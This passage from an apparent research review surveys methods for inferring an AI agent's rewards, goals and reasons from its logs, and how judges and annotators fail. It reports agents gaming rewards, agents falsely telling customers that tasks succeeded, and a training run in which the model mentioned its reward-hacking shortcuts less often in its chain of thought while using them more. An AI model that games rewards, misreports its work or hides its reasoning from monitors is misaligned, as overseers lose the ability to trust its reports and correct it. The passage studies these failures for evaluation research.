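If GRACE were run on an expert that opens chests in the maze, a program that gives a point whenever the inventory contains a key would separate the expert from a randomly moving agent fairly well, because the expert often holds a key and the random agent rarely does. An agent trained on that program would hoard keys and leave the chests closed. The third phase is meant to correct this kind of flaw in the reward. That agent's runs would join the negative set, and the search would have to find a program that scored them lower. This correction works only if the new agent actually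 exploits the flaw. Sapora and colleagues used ten rounds of new runs in MuJoCo and none in BabyAI.

GRACE made similar errors. In a BabyAI level where the agent has to open two doors in order, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must put a red ball in one room and a blue ball in the other, GRACE sometimes proposed a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues point out that a suitable negative run easily fixes such errors. Someone who already knows the goal can supply that run, but an observer trying to discover the goal may not know that the run is missing.

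Separating the states perfectly also did not guarantee a good reward for training. In one new level, the agent must open the door that matches the colour of a key. Agents trained on GRACE's reward solved it 35% of the time, against 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On a level called OpenDoorLoc, however, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 100% of the time, against 39% with the true reward. The true reward is given only at the end of a successful run, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. One of them gives more reward as the agent gets closer to its target. This makes it more useful for training but, like the shaped reward for the maze, a misleading description of what the expert values.

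The tests also gave GRACE information that an observer of an unknown agent would lack. BabyAI ends a run as soon as the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert run as a positive example, which directed the search toward the goal. In tests with several tasks at once, the program also received the instruction. They also used recordings of people setting timers on an Android phone, with negative examples from apps such as Calculator and Calendar. The resulting program reads the requested time from the instruction and gives the full reward once the matching digits are on the screen, even if the timer has not started. This program is useful for checking a known task, but an observer could learn little from it about what the people wanted.

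One of the published programs scores the states of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its comments justify the terms by what is typical of the expert's or the learner's states, but don't explain why the expert would seek such states. Some comments are also wrong about the code. One describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first feature, but the line it describes adds twice the smaller of zero and that value. A value of −1 therefore lowers the score by 2 points, and a later line subtracts another 0.5. A value of +1 lowers the score by only 2 points, so the program penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones.

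The annotator wrote the comments to explain its own program, and they are plausible but not faithful. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still came within 5% of the return that the true reward produced, so good performance would not have revealed the mistake. Reading the code does reveal it, which is an advantage of code over a neural network.

### Saying which features matter

A reward fitted to a few recordings can depend on details that just happened to accompany the behaviour. An instruction from the person who made the recordings can help rule these out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm in a curve and says, "Stay away from the laptop." Without the instruction, the curve could equally mean that the person wants the mug close to them or prefers curved paths.

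The state consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). A neural network then learns the reward from the demonstrations, with an added penalty for depending on anything irrelevant:

L_mask = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

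Here ℓ is the instruction and s⁽ʲ⁾ is state s with random noise added to its jth number. If the person's position is irrelevant, changing it should not change the reward, so L_mask penalizes any difference. The full loss is L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL is lower when the demonstrated movements receive more reward than the alternatives, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty discourages the network from using numbers marked irrelevant, but the network can still use one that was marked by mistake. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but it worked badly with GPT-4o's masks because mistakes removed information that the reward needed. In simulation, a method that gave the network only the instruction needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match *Masked IRL*. On a real robot, using the learned reward to choose movements reduced the reward lost relative to the best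 available movements by 44.8%, or by 59.4% with perfect masks.

People often leave out part of an instruction. Hwang and colleagues tested commands such as "Stay away", which has no object, and "Table", which doesn't say what to do about the table. GPT-5 received the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end, and had to work out what would explain the difference between the two paths. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how well GPT-4o then chose the relevant features. Precision is the share of features marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that it marked.

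| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Most of GPT-4o's errors were irrelevant features that it marked as relevant. Even with clear instructions, these made up about a fifth of the features it marked relevant. Including them leaves some ambiguity but does not remove anything important. With vague instructions, GPT-4o also missed about a tenth of the relevant features.

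The method assumes that the instruction describes what the demonstrator values, which is reasonable when a person is explaining their own movements. An AI agent's stated goal is riskier to rely on, because a mask based on it could make the reward network ignore the feature that the agent was pursuing, such as the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

### Written rubrics

Some requirements, such as "do not promise the customer anything the records don't support", are hard to turn into code or a list of features. A rubric states them in ordinary language, and a language model, usually called a judge, scores a step or run against the rubric. Nearly all work on rubrics concerns rewards for a known task. The main attempts to write down a model's own reward as a rubric concern the training goals of language models.

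People usually write the rubric by hand. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, a method that instead learns the rubric from runs with known outcomes. RubricForge starts with a general rubric and has the judge score some of the runs. It then gives a language model the runs that the judge got wrong, with their true outcomes, and the model rewrites the rubric to describe the evidence that the judge missed. RubricForge tries many revisions, keeps the rubric with which the judge's scores best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs, and uses it unchanged afterwards.

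They tested this on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated airline and shop customers and a program checks the final state of the database. The learned rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had fulfilled the request and whether its tools had returned errors. In one run, a booking failed because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. The judge accepted the run when using the general rubric but rejected it when using the learned one.

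Among 52 failed runs, the judge wrongly passed nine with the general rubric and six with the learned one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as many, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs. Marking every run as a failure would have been 84% accurate, compared with 77% for the judge with the learned rubric. The judge was a model with only 7 billion parameters, which limits what any rubric could achieve. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the learned rubric and 23 with the general one.

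A rubric also limits what a judge can report. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the judge for their own company's food-ordering agent, whose rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. People found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart, fit none of these categories. The judge's notes still described many of them. In 114 conversations, the notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, but in 113 of these the judge recorded it under brand voice, so anyone using only the scores would have tried to fix the agent's tone.

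### Judges that believe the agent

An agent's log often ends with its own account of what it achieved. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment shows that it did not. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. In AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps such as email and payments, agents that could report either success or failure claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they gave a status.

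Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tau2-bench runs with five prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges gave runs that contained confident language about completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completing the task, regardless of the actual outcome.

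On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54 at telling false successes from admitted failures, partly because it was given only the sequence of calls the agent had made. These judges are older than the best current models, but they did worse than a much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases. Trained on runs with known outcomes, the classifier reached 0.83 on unseen tau2-bench tasks. It had learned which phrases tended to accompany failure, whereas the judges took similar phrases as signs of success.

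Some judges are too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on web-agent runs that experts had labelled. When the judges that write out their answers called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. They reliably spotted unnecessary repeated actions but were poor at spotting unintended side effects. A small model built to output decisions recognised 88% of successful runs, but it was right only 65% of the time when it called a run successful. A developer can make a judge stricter by raising its threshold for success, so that it accepts fewer failed runs but misses more successful ones. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

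### Judging step by step

If the agent's final message is unreliable, a judge can check the steps that led to it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk in which a script handles every case correctly, then added one fault to each of 300 runs. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

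A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of those four types. It wasn't detecting them, because its input was identical for the matching runs without faults and it flagged those just as often. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it had almost perfect recall but couldn't tell good runs from bad.

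Having the 14-billion-parameter judge check the steps did not ensure that it checked the reply against them. One type of fault added an invented promise to the customer, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. The instruction also affected which faults the judge caught. When it was shown every step but told to report only whether the reply was acceptable, it missed most of the cases where the agent had called a redundant tool.

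Mohammadi also let a language model run the support desk for 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge caught only six of these, though it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had added by hand. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then given an answer that sounded like a resolution.

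*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced data scientists to check the errors that judges reported in customer-service and data-analysis runs. Each judge had seen the log only up to the step being judged, while the data scientists saw the whole run.

| Judge | Errors reported | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | No error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
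| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |

More reasoning made the same model much more accurate. Qwen3 raised the fewest false alarms, but it found and correctly explained about 100 fewer real errors than GPT-OSS did at high effort. The data scientists reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so Pisupati and colleagues cannot say how many errors all three judges missed. About a quarter of each judge's reports gave a poor reason for a real error. These reports are good enough for a training program that uses only the score, but they would mislead a developer trying to fix the agent.

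### Choosing a form

A reward written as code is clearly better for finding out what an agent values, because an evaluator can change one term and see what difference it makes. A rubric is easier to read, but its effect depends on how the judge interprets it, so another model may give different scores for the same rubric. A preference-based reward is the hardest to inspect because the network does not record the annotator's reasons for each choice.

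These methods need the language model at different times. In *Motif*, the model compares messages once, and the reward network then works without it. GRACE averaged about 2,000 calls to a language model for each MuJoCo task, but the resulting program takes almost no compute to run. A judge with a rubric needs the model for every run it scores. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. Sapora and colleagues trained their BabyAI agents for 10 million steps, with at most 100 steps in a run. Judging at least 100,000 such runs one after another at that speed would take about 12 days. The judge is fast enough to check a few hundred logs, but slow for training an agent.

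Training is also the use most likely to expose flaws in a reward, because the agent will find whatever behaviour earns a high score, intended or not. The NetHack agent, for example, found a way to score highly by using a hallucinogen. An agent trained on the scores of Advani's judges could learn to write more confident closing messages, since those raised its score whether or not the task was complete. GRACE's third phase is the most direct defence among these methods, because it looks for such behaviour and corrects the reward program. A person can also read the program and spot an obvious loophole before training begins.

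Code is a poor choice when the reward depends on images or on the meaning of a long conversation. In those cases, a developer can have a program check the facts that the environment records, such as whether a refund exists, and leave the rest to a judge.

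## What inferred labels assume about faithful explanation

An annotator's answer can be good enough for one use and wrong for another. The thought "There is a key next to me, and the chest to the north needs one, so I'll move east" would be a sound example for training a new agent to open chests, because everything in it was visible at step 14. But it would be a false explanation of the move if the logged agent heads for every key it sees.

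| Use of the label | What it must be true to | How it could fail in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for people | The cause of the action | It mentions the chest, but the agent would have taken the key anyway |
| Thought used as training data | What was visible before the action | It mentions a second chest that only came into view six steps later |
| Hindsight goal | What the run achieved | It says "collect three keys", but the run ended with two |
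| Inferred reward | The preferences of an agent that is competent at getting what it wants | The agent wants chests but often fails to open them, so the reward favours keys |
| Check on an agent | The agent's objective | It repeats the stated goal, "open chests", for an agent that collects keys |

Some of these conditions are easy to check. A program can count the keys at the end of a run, and a person reading the log can see whether a thought mentions something that had not yet appeared. A cause or an objective is much harder to check because the log does not record it. An inferred reward also depends on how competent the agent is, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine that.

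Labels made for one purpose can also be used for another. For example, thought completion, a method from He and colleagues, generates first-person reasons for recorded clicks. Those reasons may be good training data, but an evaluator who treated them as a record of the person's thoughts would be relying on an unchecked claim.

### Two gaps

An annotator's output can be unfaithful in two ways. Its rationale for the agent's action may not match the process that produced the action, which we call the agent gap. The reason it writes for its own label may also differ from whatever led it to choose that label, which we call the annotator gap.

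Suppose an annotator receives an agent's instructions, which are to open chests, and logs of ten runs from levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. It labels the agent's goal as opening chests and explains that the agent opened one whenever it had a key. If the agent's real goal is to collect keys, there is an agent gap. There may also be an annotator gap, because the annotator may have taken its label from the instructions and then picked out events that fit it. In that case, it might have given the same label to a log full of detours to fetch spare keys.

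A correct label doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, or vice versa. If the agent really is after chests, an annotator that copied that goal from the instructions has the right label but gives a false account of how it chose it. An annotator can also report accurately how it weighed the evidence and still be wrong about the agent.

A gap between an annotator's label and its stated reason matters most when someone reads the reason to decide whether to trust the label. Two examples are GRACE's inaccurate comments on its own code and the food-ordering judge's notes, which did not match its scores.

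### When the annotator knows what happened next

Developers of self-driving cars have many recordings of driving but no record of the reasoning behind each manoeuvre. They often show a vision-language model the path the car went on to take and have it write the reasoning afterwards. The model may then work backwards from the path to a justification. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect trajectory anchoring bias.

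They tested it on 100 scenes in which the car did something that its current motion did not suggest, such as braking hard or turning sharply. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large vision-language model, wrote reasoning for each scene twice, using the same 12 camera images and instructions to work out what the car should do. The only difference between the prompts was a block of ten coordinates that gave the car's path over the next five seconds. Neither prompt included an instruction to justify that path.

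Two people then scored the reasoning without knowing which prompt had produced it or where the car had gone. They counted a hallucination as severe if the reasoning included something important that was made up, such as an object, event or traffic signal. The rate of severe hallucinations was 29.0% when the path was hidden and 50.0% when it was shown. In one example, the model made up a sign that required the car to turn. The raters also compared the two versions of the reasoning for each scene side by side. They preferred the one written without the path in 121 of 200 judgements and the one written with it in 48, and called the rest ties.

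Only one block of text changed, so the path itself very likely caused the difference. The scenes were deliberately difficult, though, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary driving. Even with the path hidden, more than a quarter of the ratings found a severe hallucination.

Huang and colleagues call what they measured causal faithfulness, but the raters had no access to the driver's reasons and could only judge whether the reasoning fitted the scene. If the reasoning was written without the path, raters might even find an argument for braking convincing in a scene where the driver sped up. The scores are therefore a better measure of the thoughts as training data than as explanations of what the driver did.

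### Deciding before seeing the answer

Huang and colleagues keep the path as a check on the model's decision. The model first reads the scene and makes a decision, such as slowing down and going straight. It then gets a list of possible paths, one of which closely matches the path the car took, and picks the one that best fits its decision, which a program can grade.

This order made a large difference to a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It picked the right path 28.1% of the time when it saw the scene and the paths together, and 56.6% when it decided first. After training with a reward for correct choices, these figures rose to 61.1% and 76.4%.

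Rewarding correct choices barely improved the faithfulness of the reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning of the model that decided first scored 0.431 before training and 0.442 after. To improve it, Huang and colleagues had a judge score the reasoning against a list of relevant facts about the scene, then multiplied the reward for the choice by that score. A wrong choice therefore received no reward, and a right choice with poor reasoning received little. This raised the faithfulness score to 0.658.

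An annotator can follow the same order with other logs by predicting the agent's move before seeing it, as SynthesizeMe and LAIP do. But a wrong prediction leaves the real move unexplained, and if the annotator then sees the move and tries again, it is explaining a result it already knows.

### Three measures of anchoring

Developers who do show the annotator the answer often tell it to write as if it didn't know. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave a model a question Q and a finished answer A, and had it write reasoning R that led from Q to A. A student model trained on R would later have to reason without the answer, so the researchers used three measures of how strongly R depended on A.

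Lexical anchoring measures how many of the answer's distinctive words turn up in the reasoning:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) tf_A(w)

The sums cover the meaningful words in the answer that are not already in the question. The terms tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) count how often word w occurs in the reasoning and the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight. In the maze, the question might describe the key and the chest, and the answer might be "Fetch the key, then unlock the chest." The sums then cover only "fetch" and "unlock". If the reasoning contains "unlock" once but not "fetch", and the two words are equally rare, lexical anchoring is 0.5.

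Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the reasoning word by word. ("Trajectory" here refers to the course of the writing, not the path of a car.)

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ [H(p(· | Q, R_<t)) − H(p(· | Q, A, R_<t))]

|R| is the length of the reasoning in tokens, R_<t is the reasoning before token t, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Suppose that without the answer the model gives "key" and "chest" equal chances of coming next, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If seeing the answer shifts the chances to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. That token contributes 0.53 bits to the average.

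Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the finished reasoning helps to predict the answer:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. If the reasoning raises the probability of a one-token answer from 25% to 50%, the score is 0.5.

Sound reasoning should make its conclusion easier to predict, and a good explanation should make an action less surprising, so a low score is not always better. The measures are most useful for comparing several ways of writing reasoning for the same questions and answers.

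### Why hiding the answer backfired

Peng and colleagues compared four prompts on requests that people had sent to chatbots, with 5,000 examples for each. The first had no special instruction. The second included an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and the third added threats to a stronger version of that instruction. The fourth had the model write an outline, or skeleton, before the reasoning. The table shows the results on an adjusted scale that runs from reasoning written without the answer at the low end to a copy of the answer at the high end.

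| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Do not reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made it reuse slightly fewer of the answer's words, but also made the course of its writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model that must not reveal an answer may similarly have to check each word against it.

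The comparison is plausible, but the measurements don't show that the model checks anything internally. The score could rise for a simpler reason. If a writer is avoiding the word "chest", someone who knows that can predict the roundabout phrasing better than someone who doesn't.

This result is a reason to doubt instructions like the one He and colleagues gave Claude, to leave out hindsight and write as if thinking in real time. An annotator can follow that instruction and remove every visible sign of the known action while the action still shapes the explanation. Peng and colleagues did not test recorded clicks or other action logs, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

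### A skeleton before the reasoning

The skeleton gives the model a list of steps to follow, rather than something to avoid. Each step has a short summary and one of eight tags: planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching. The summaries describe what to do without giving any values, so a step might be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".

The model writes the skeleton from the question and the answer. It then writes the full reasoning from the question, the answer and the skeleton. For step 14 in the maze, the skeleton might be:

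- Retrieval: list the objects in view.
- Inference: work out which of them are useful now.
- Planning: choose a direction.

The answer stays visible throughout, so the method reduces the answer's influence without removing it. Peng and colleagues found that the skeleton raised the share of pieces of reasoning that scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring from 38.0% to 54.8%, while telling the model to hide the answer lowered it to 36.7%. Models still sometimes left out tags or put details of the answer in the skeleton. A further version therefore trains a teacher model to write in this format and uses its output as training data.

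They then trained other models on each kind of reasoning. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on general requests (ArenaHard), multi-turn conversations (MultiChallenge) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
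| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, trained teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The model had scored 70.0 on AIME before any of this training, so even the best version of the training lowered its score a lot. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to training data with little competition-level mathematics, and partly to reasoning written by a model that already had the conclusion. Such reasoning rarely includes the exploration or hesitation that a student needs on an unfamiliar problem.

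In a smaller comparison, a strong model reasoned normally, without seeing the answer, and a student trained on that reasoning scored 45.2 on ArenaHard. The student's score fell to 44.0 when the strong model saw the answer with no special instruction, and rose to 48.2 when the skeleton was added. Seeing the answer therefore helped only when the skeleton limited its influence.

A skeleton protects less against a mistaken prior. An annotator whose prior is that the maze agent seeks chests could write "Inference: connect the nearby object to the locked one." That line contains the mistake even though it gives no values and doesn't name the move.

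### The agent's own reasoning

Agents built on language models usually write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The log therefore contains the agent's own stated reason, written before the outcome was known. An annotator may still have to guess why the agent acted, because the agent may have settled on the action before writing anything.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of this in five small models, which answered yes-or-no questions after reasoning step by step. They recorded the activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the first word of reasoning. They then averaged the activations that led to each answer and took the difference:

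w = μ_yes − μ_no

The alignment of a new question's activations with the direction w predicted the final answer very well on three of the four tasks. The AUROC (0.5 means guessing) was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms in sentences and on judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable, and 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether sentences about sports were plausible.

It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning also improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote. An agent's reasoning may therefore be more informative about a long route through several locked doors than about a step towards a key in the next square.

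Predicting an answer early doesn't prove that it was already fixed. Cox and colleagues therefore added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction. The models then produced two kinds of bad reasoning:

- In confabulation, the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.
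- In non-entailment, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

They applied the push at every word, including the answer itself, so the experiment shows that this direction affects the answer but doesn't show exactly when the model commits to it. In another test, they put a mistake into the reasoning about anachronisms, and every model changed its answer more than half the time, which suggests that the commitment can be undone. The models were much smaller than those behind current agents, and pushing rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

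The result is also relevant to the annotator gap, because annotators are language models too. Moving the explanation before the scores in Gusmão and colleagues' prompt would allow the explanation to influence the scores, but an annotator could still have settled on a goal before writing it.

### Training that changes what an agent writes

Training can make an agent's written reasoning less reliable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A small training run, separate from Google's production models, also put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

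Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. But this evidence comes from one small run with that pressure, in which the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts.

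Evaluators who receive only a log usually can't tell whether training put pressure on the reasoning in it. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is good evidence that the agent considered one, but the absence of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't, and an annotator that summarises the reasoning will repeat any omission. It helps to check the actions and their results separately, since the rise in Google's run was visible in the solutions but not in the reasoning.

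### Useful without being faithful

Labels can improve an agent even if nobody knows whether they are right about why it acted. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained an agent only on its own explanations of what it had done. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent, built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, tries to fix a software bug and receives feedback from tests.
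2. The same model reads the log and writes a retrospection. This names an important decision or assumption, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson would apply again.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write that retrospection. The actions in the log serve only as context, so training never rewards the model for repeating them.
4. The agent tries new tasks without access to the written lessons, and the cycle repeats.

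Twenty rounds of training raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0% after 40 rounds. The six-task lead over GRPO could be chance, but the gain over the original model is 25 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, the original model scored 23.9%. The paper gives the trained agent's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another.

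The agent could also learn from tasks it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. GRPO learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it gets no signal when they all fail. After 40 rounds of training on a single such task, the agent succeeded in 1.75% of attempts in one case and 3.29% in another.

Light and colleagues judged the retrospections by how well the agent did afterwards and used no independent filter for quality. A retrospection could therefore be wrong about why an attempt failed and still teach something useful. For example, "I should have run the failing test before editing the file" is good advice even if the real problem was a misread error message.

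The content seems to have mattered. After ten rounds, 32% of the correct steps in a set of old logs had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised the likelihood of both by about the same amount. When Light and colleagues asked for retrospections about how a successful attempt could have been more direct, the agent's later attempts used 13.1% fewer turns. These results suggest that the agent absorbed the advice, but advice about a better approach need not accurately explain what produced the old one.

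It is less clear how inaccurate labels can be before they stop helping. Murty and colleagues found that even shuffled instructions helped their web agent slightly, while Ding found that random ones gave much less benefit than correct ones. Both studies used labels for what a run had achieved, which is easier to verify than why the agent acted. A developer can measure whether labels improve an agent without knowing why it acted, but an evaluator who wants to know the agent's objective must also determine why it acted.

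### Better actions with or without the reasoning

An agent that improves after training on written reasons may not be acting on better reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* by having agents choose each action in two ways, once after writing their reasoning and once immediately. The agents did simulated household tasks, science experiments and tasks that required calling software tools.

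The agents chose better actions when they reasoned first, and this held throughout training. But the actions they chose without reasoning improved by a similar amount, so the advantage of reasoning stayed about the same. The actions chosen with and without reasoning also agreed more often as training went on. Much of what the agents had learned was therefore available before they wrote any reasoning.

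Liu and colleagues then replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. Agents from later in training performed better, but they were more likely to ignore the replacement and choose the action they would have chosen without any reasoning. Their written reasoning therefore had less effect on what they did.

The likely explanation is that the agents relied more on their prompts than on their reasoning. An agent's prompt contains the task, the history of the run and the latest feedback, and is usually much longer than its reasoning. When the agents chose an action, nearly 80% of their attention, a measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, went to the prompt. The prompt's length accounts for some of that share, but more than half of the individual tokens that received the most attention were also in the prompt. On tasks with shorter prompts,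 the two kinds of action did not come to agree much more over training.

This weakens the case for treating a successful agent's reasoning as an account of its decisions. It also adds to the doubt about how much the inferred thoughts contributed to the gains of PC Agent-E and VideoAgentTrek.

Liu and colleagues tried to shift the balance by training on the reasoning alone for some of the examples and leaving out the signal from the final action. For these examples, the loss was

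L_cot = −Σ M(t) log p(y_t | p, y_<t)

where p inside the brackets is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and M(t) is 1 for reasoning and 0 for everything else. The change improved scores on unfamiliar tasks in most combinations of environment and model size. Like the retrospection results, this suggests that learning to write reasons can improve later actions. Neither result requires those reasons to describe what actually produced the actions in the training data.

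## Testing whether an inferred reason is right

Reading a rationale closely is a poor way to tell whether it is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers to commonsense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Adding a GPT-4o argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by almost half a point. When language models rated the same answers, the increase was 0.8 to 1.0 points. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue study also could not reliably spot invented facts.

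A better approach is to work out what else should be true if the rationale is right, and check that. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a test supports an explanation only if a system that merely composes plausible reasons would do worse on it. For example, one model could predict people's choices from statistical patterns, and a second could write a story about each prediction. Together they could score well for accuracy and plausibility without identifying the cause of any choice.

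The table lists six tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it needs | How a wrong reason could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the action | A second language model | A wrong reason can point to the same action as the right one |
| Swap the action | Altered copies of the log | The annotator may know which moves are sensible without knowing this agent's goal |
| Predict new behaviour | More logs of the same agent | Two goals may predict the same moves in the new logs |
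| Use agents with known goals | Specially built agents | The method may work on these agents and fail on others |
| Change the environment | The ability to run the agent | Several goals may explain the new behaviour |
| Look inside the agent | Access to its network | The network may hold information that it does not use |

### Withhold the action

In this test, a second model receives the situation and the rationale but not the action, and has to work out what the agent did. For the café order, "I like orange juice" would do better on this test than "I was feeling thirsty". *Recon*, the method from Zhu and colleagues, uses this to choose between rationales for things people said in conversation:

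1. A language model reads the conversation and the person's actual reply, and writes four candidate pieces of reasoning.
2. For each candidate, a model that sees only the conversation and the reasoning writes the reply it would expect.
3. A judge compares each of these replies with the real one for style, intent and values.
4. The method keeps the candidate whose reply came closest.

Reasoning that quoted the reply would pass the test trivially, so the prompt forbids quoting it. An informative reason can still be hard to distinguish from a leaked answer, since "I like orange juice" nearly names the order.

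Zhu and colleagues then measured whether the chosen reasoning helped to predict new replies. A model received eight of a person's earlier replies, with the chosen reasoning attached, and wrote that person's next reply in a new conversation. A judge compared this reply with one based on the same examples but with ordinary after-the-fact reasoning, written once without selection. The win rates exclude ties, so 50% means no difference.

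| How the reasoning was produced | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of four candidates, Qwen3-8B | 54.7% |
| Best of four candidates, GPT-5-mini | 53.5% |
| Training on the reconstruction score, Qwen3-4B | 70.0% |
| Training on the accuracy of the reply alone, Qwen3-8B | 38.4% |

The gain from selection is small. With a judge from another developer, the 54.7% fell to 52.1%, and only the Supreme Court data showed a clear advantage. Two people who compared 100 pairs of replies based on GPT-5-mini's reasoning favoured *Recon* at a higher rate, 60.7%. The 70.0% is a best case from one source, Prime Minister's Questions. The same training gave 56.4% with a Llama model and 50.0% with Qwen3-8B.

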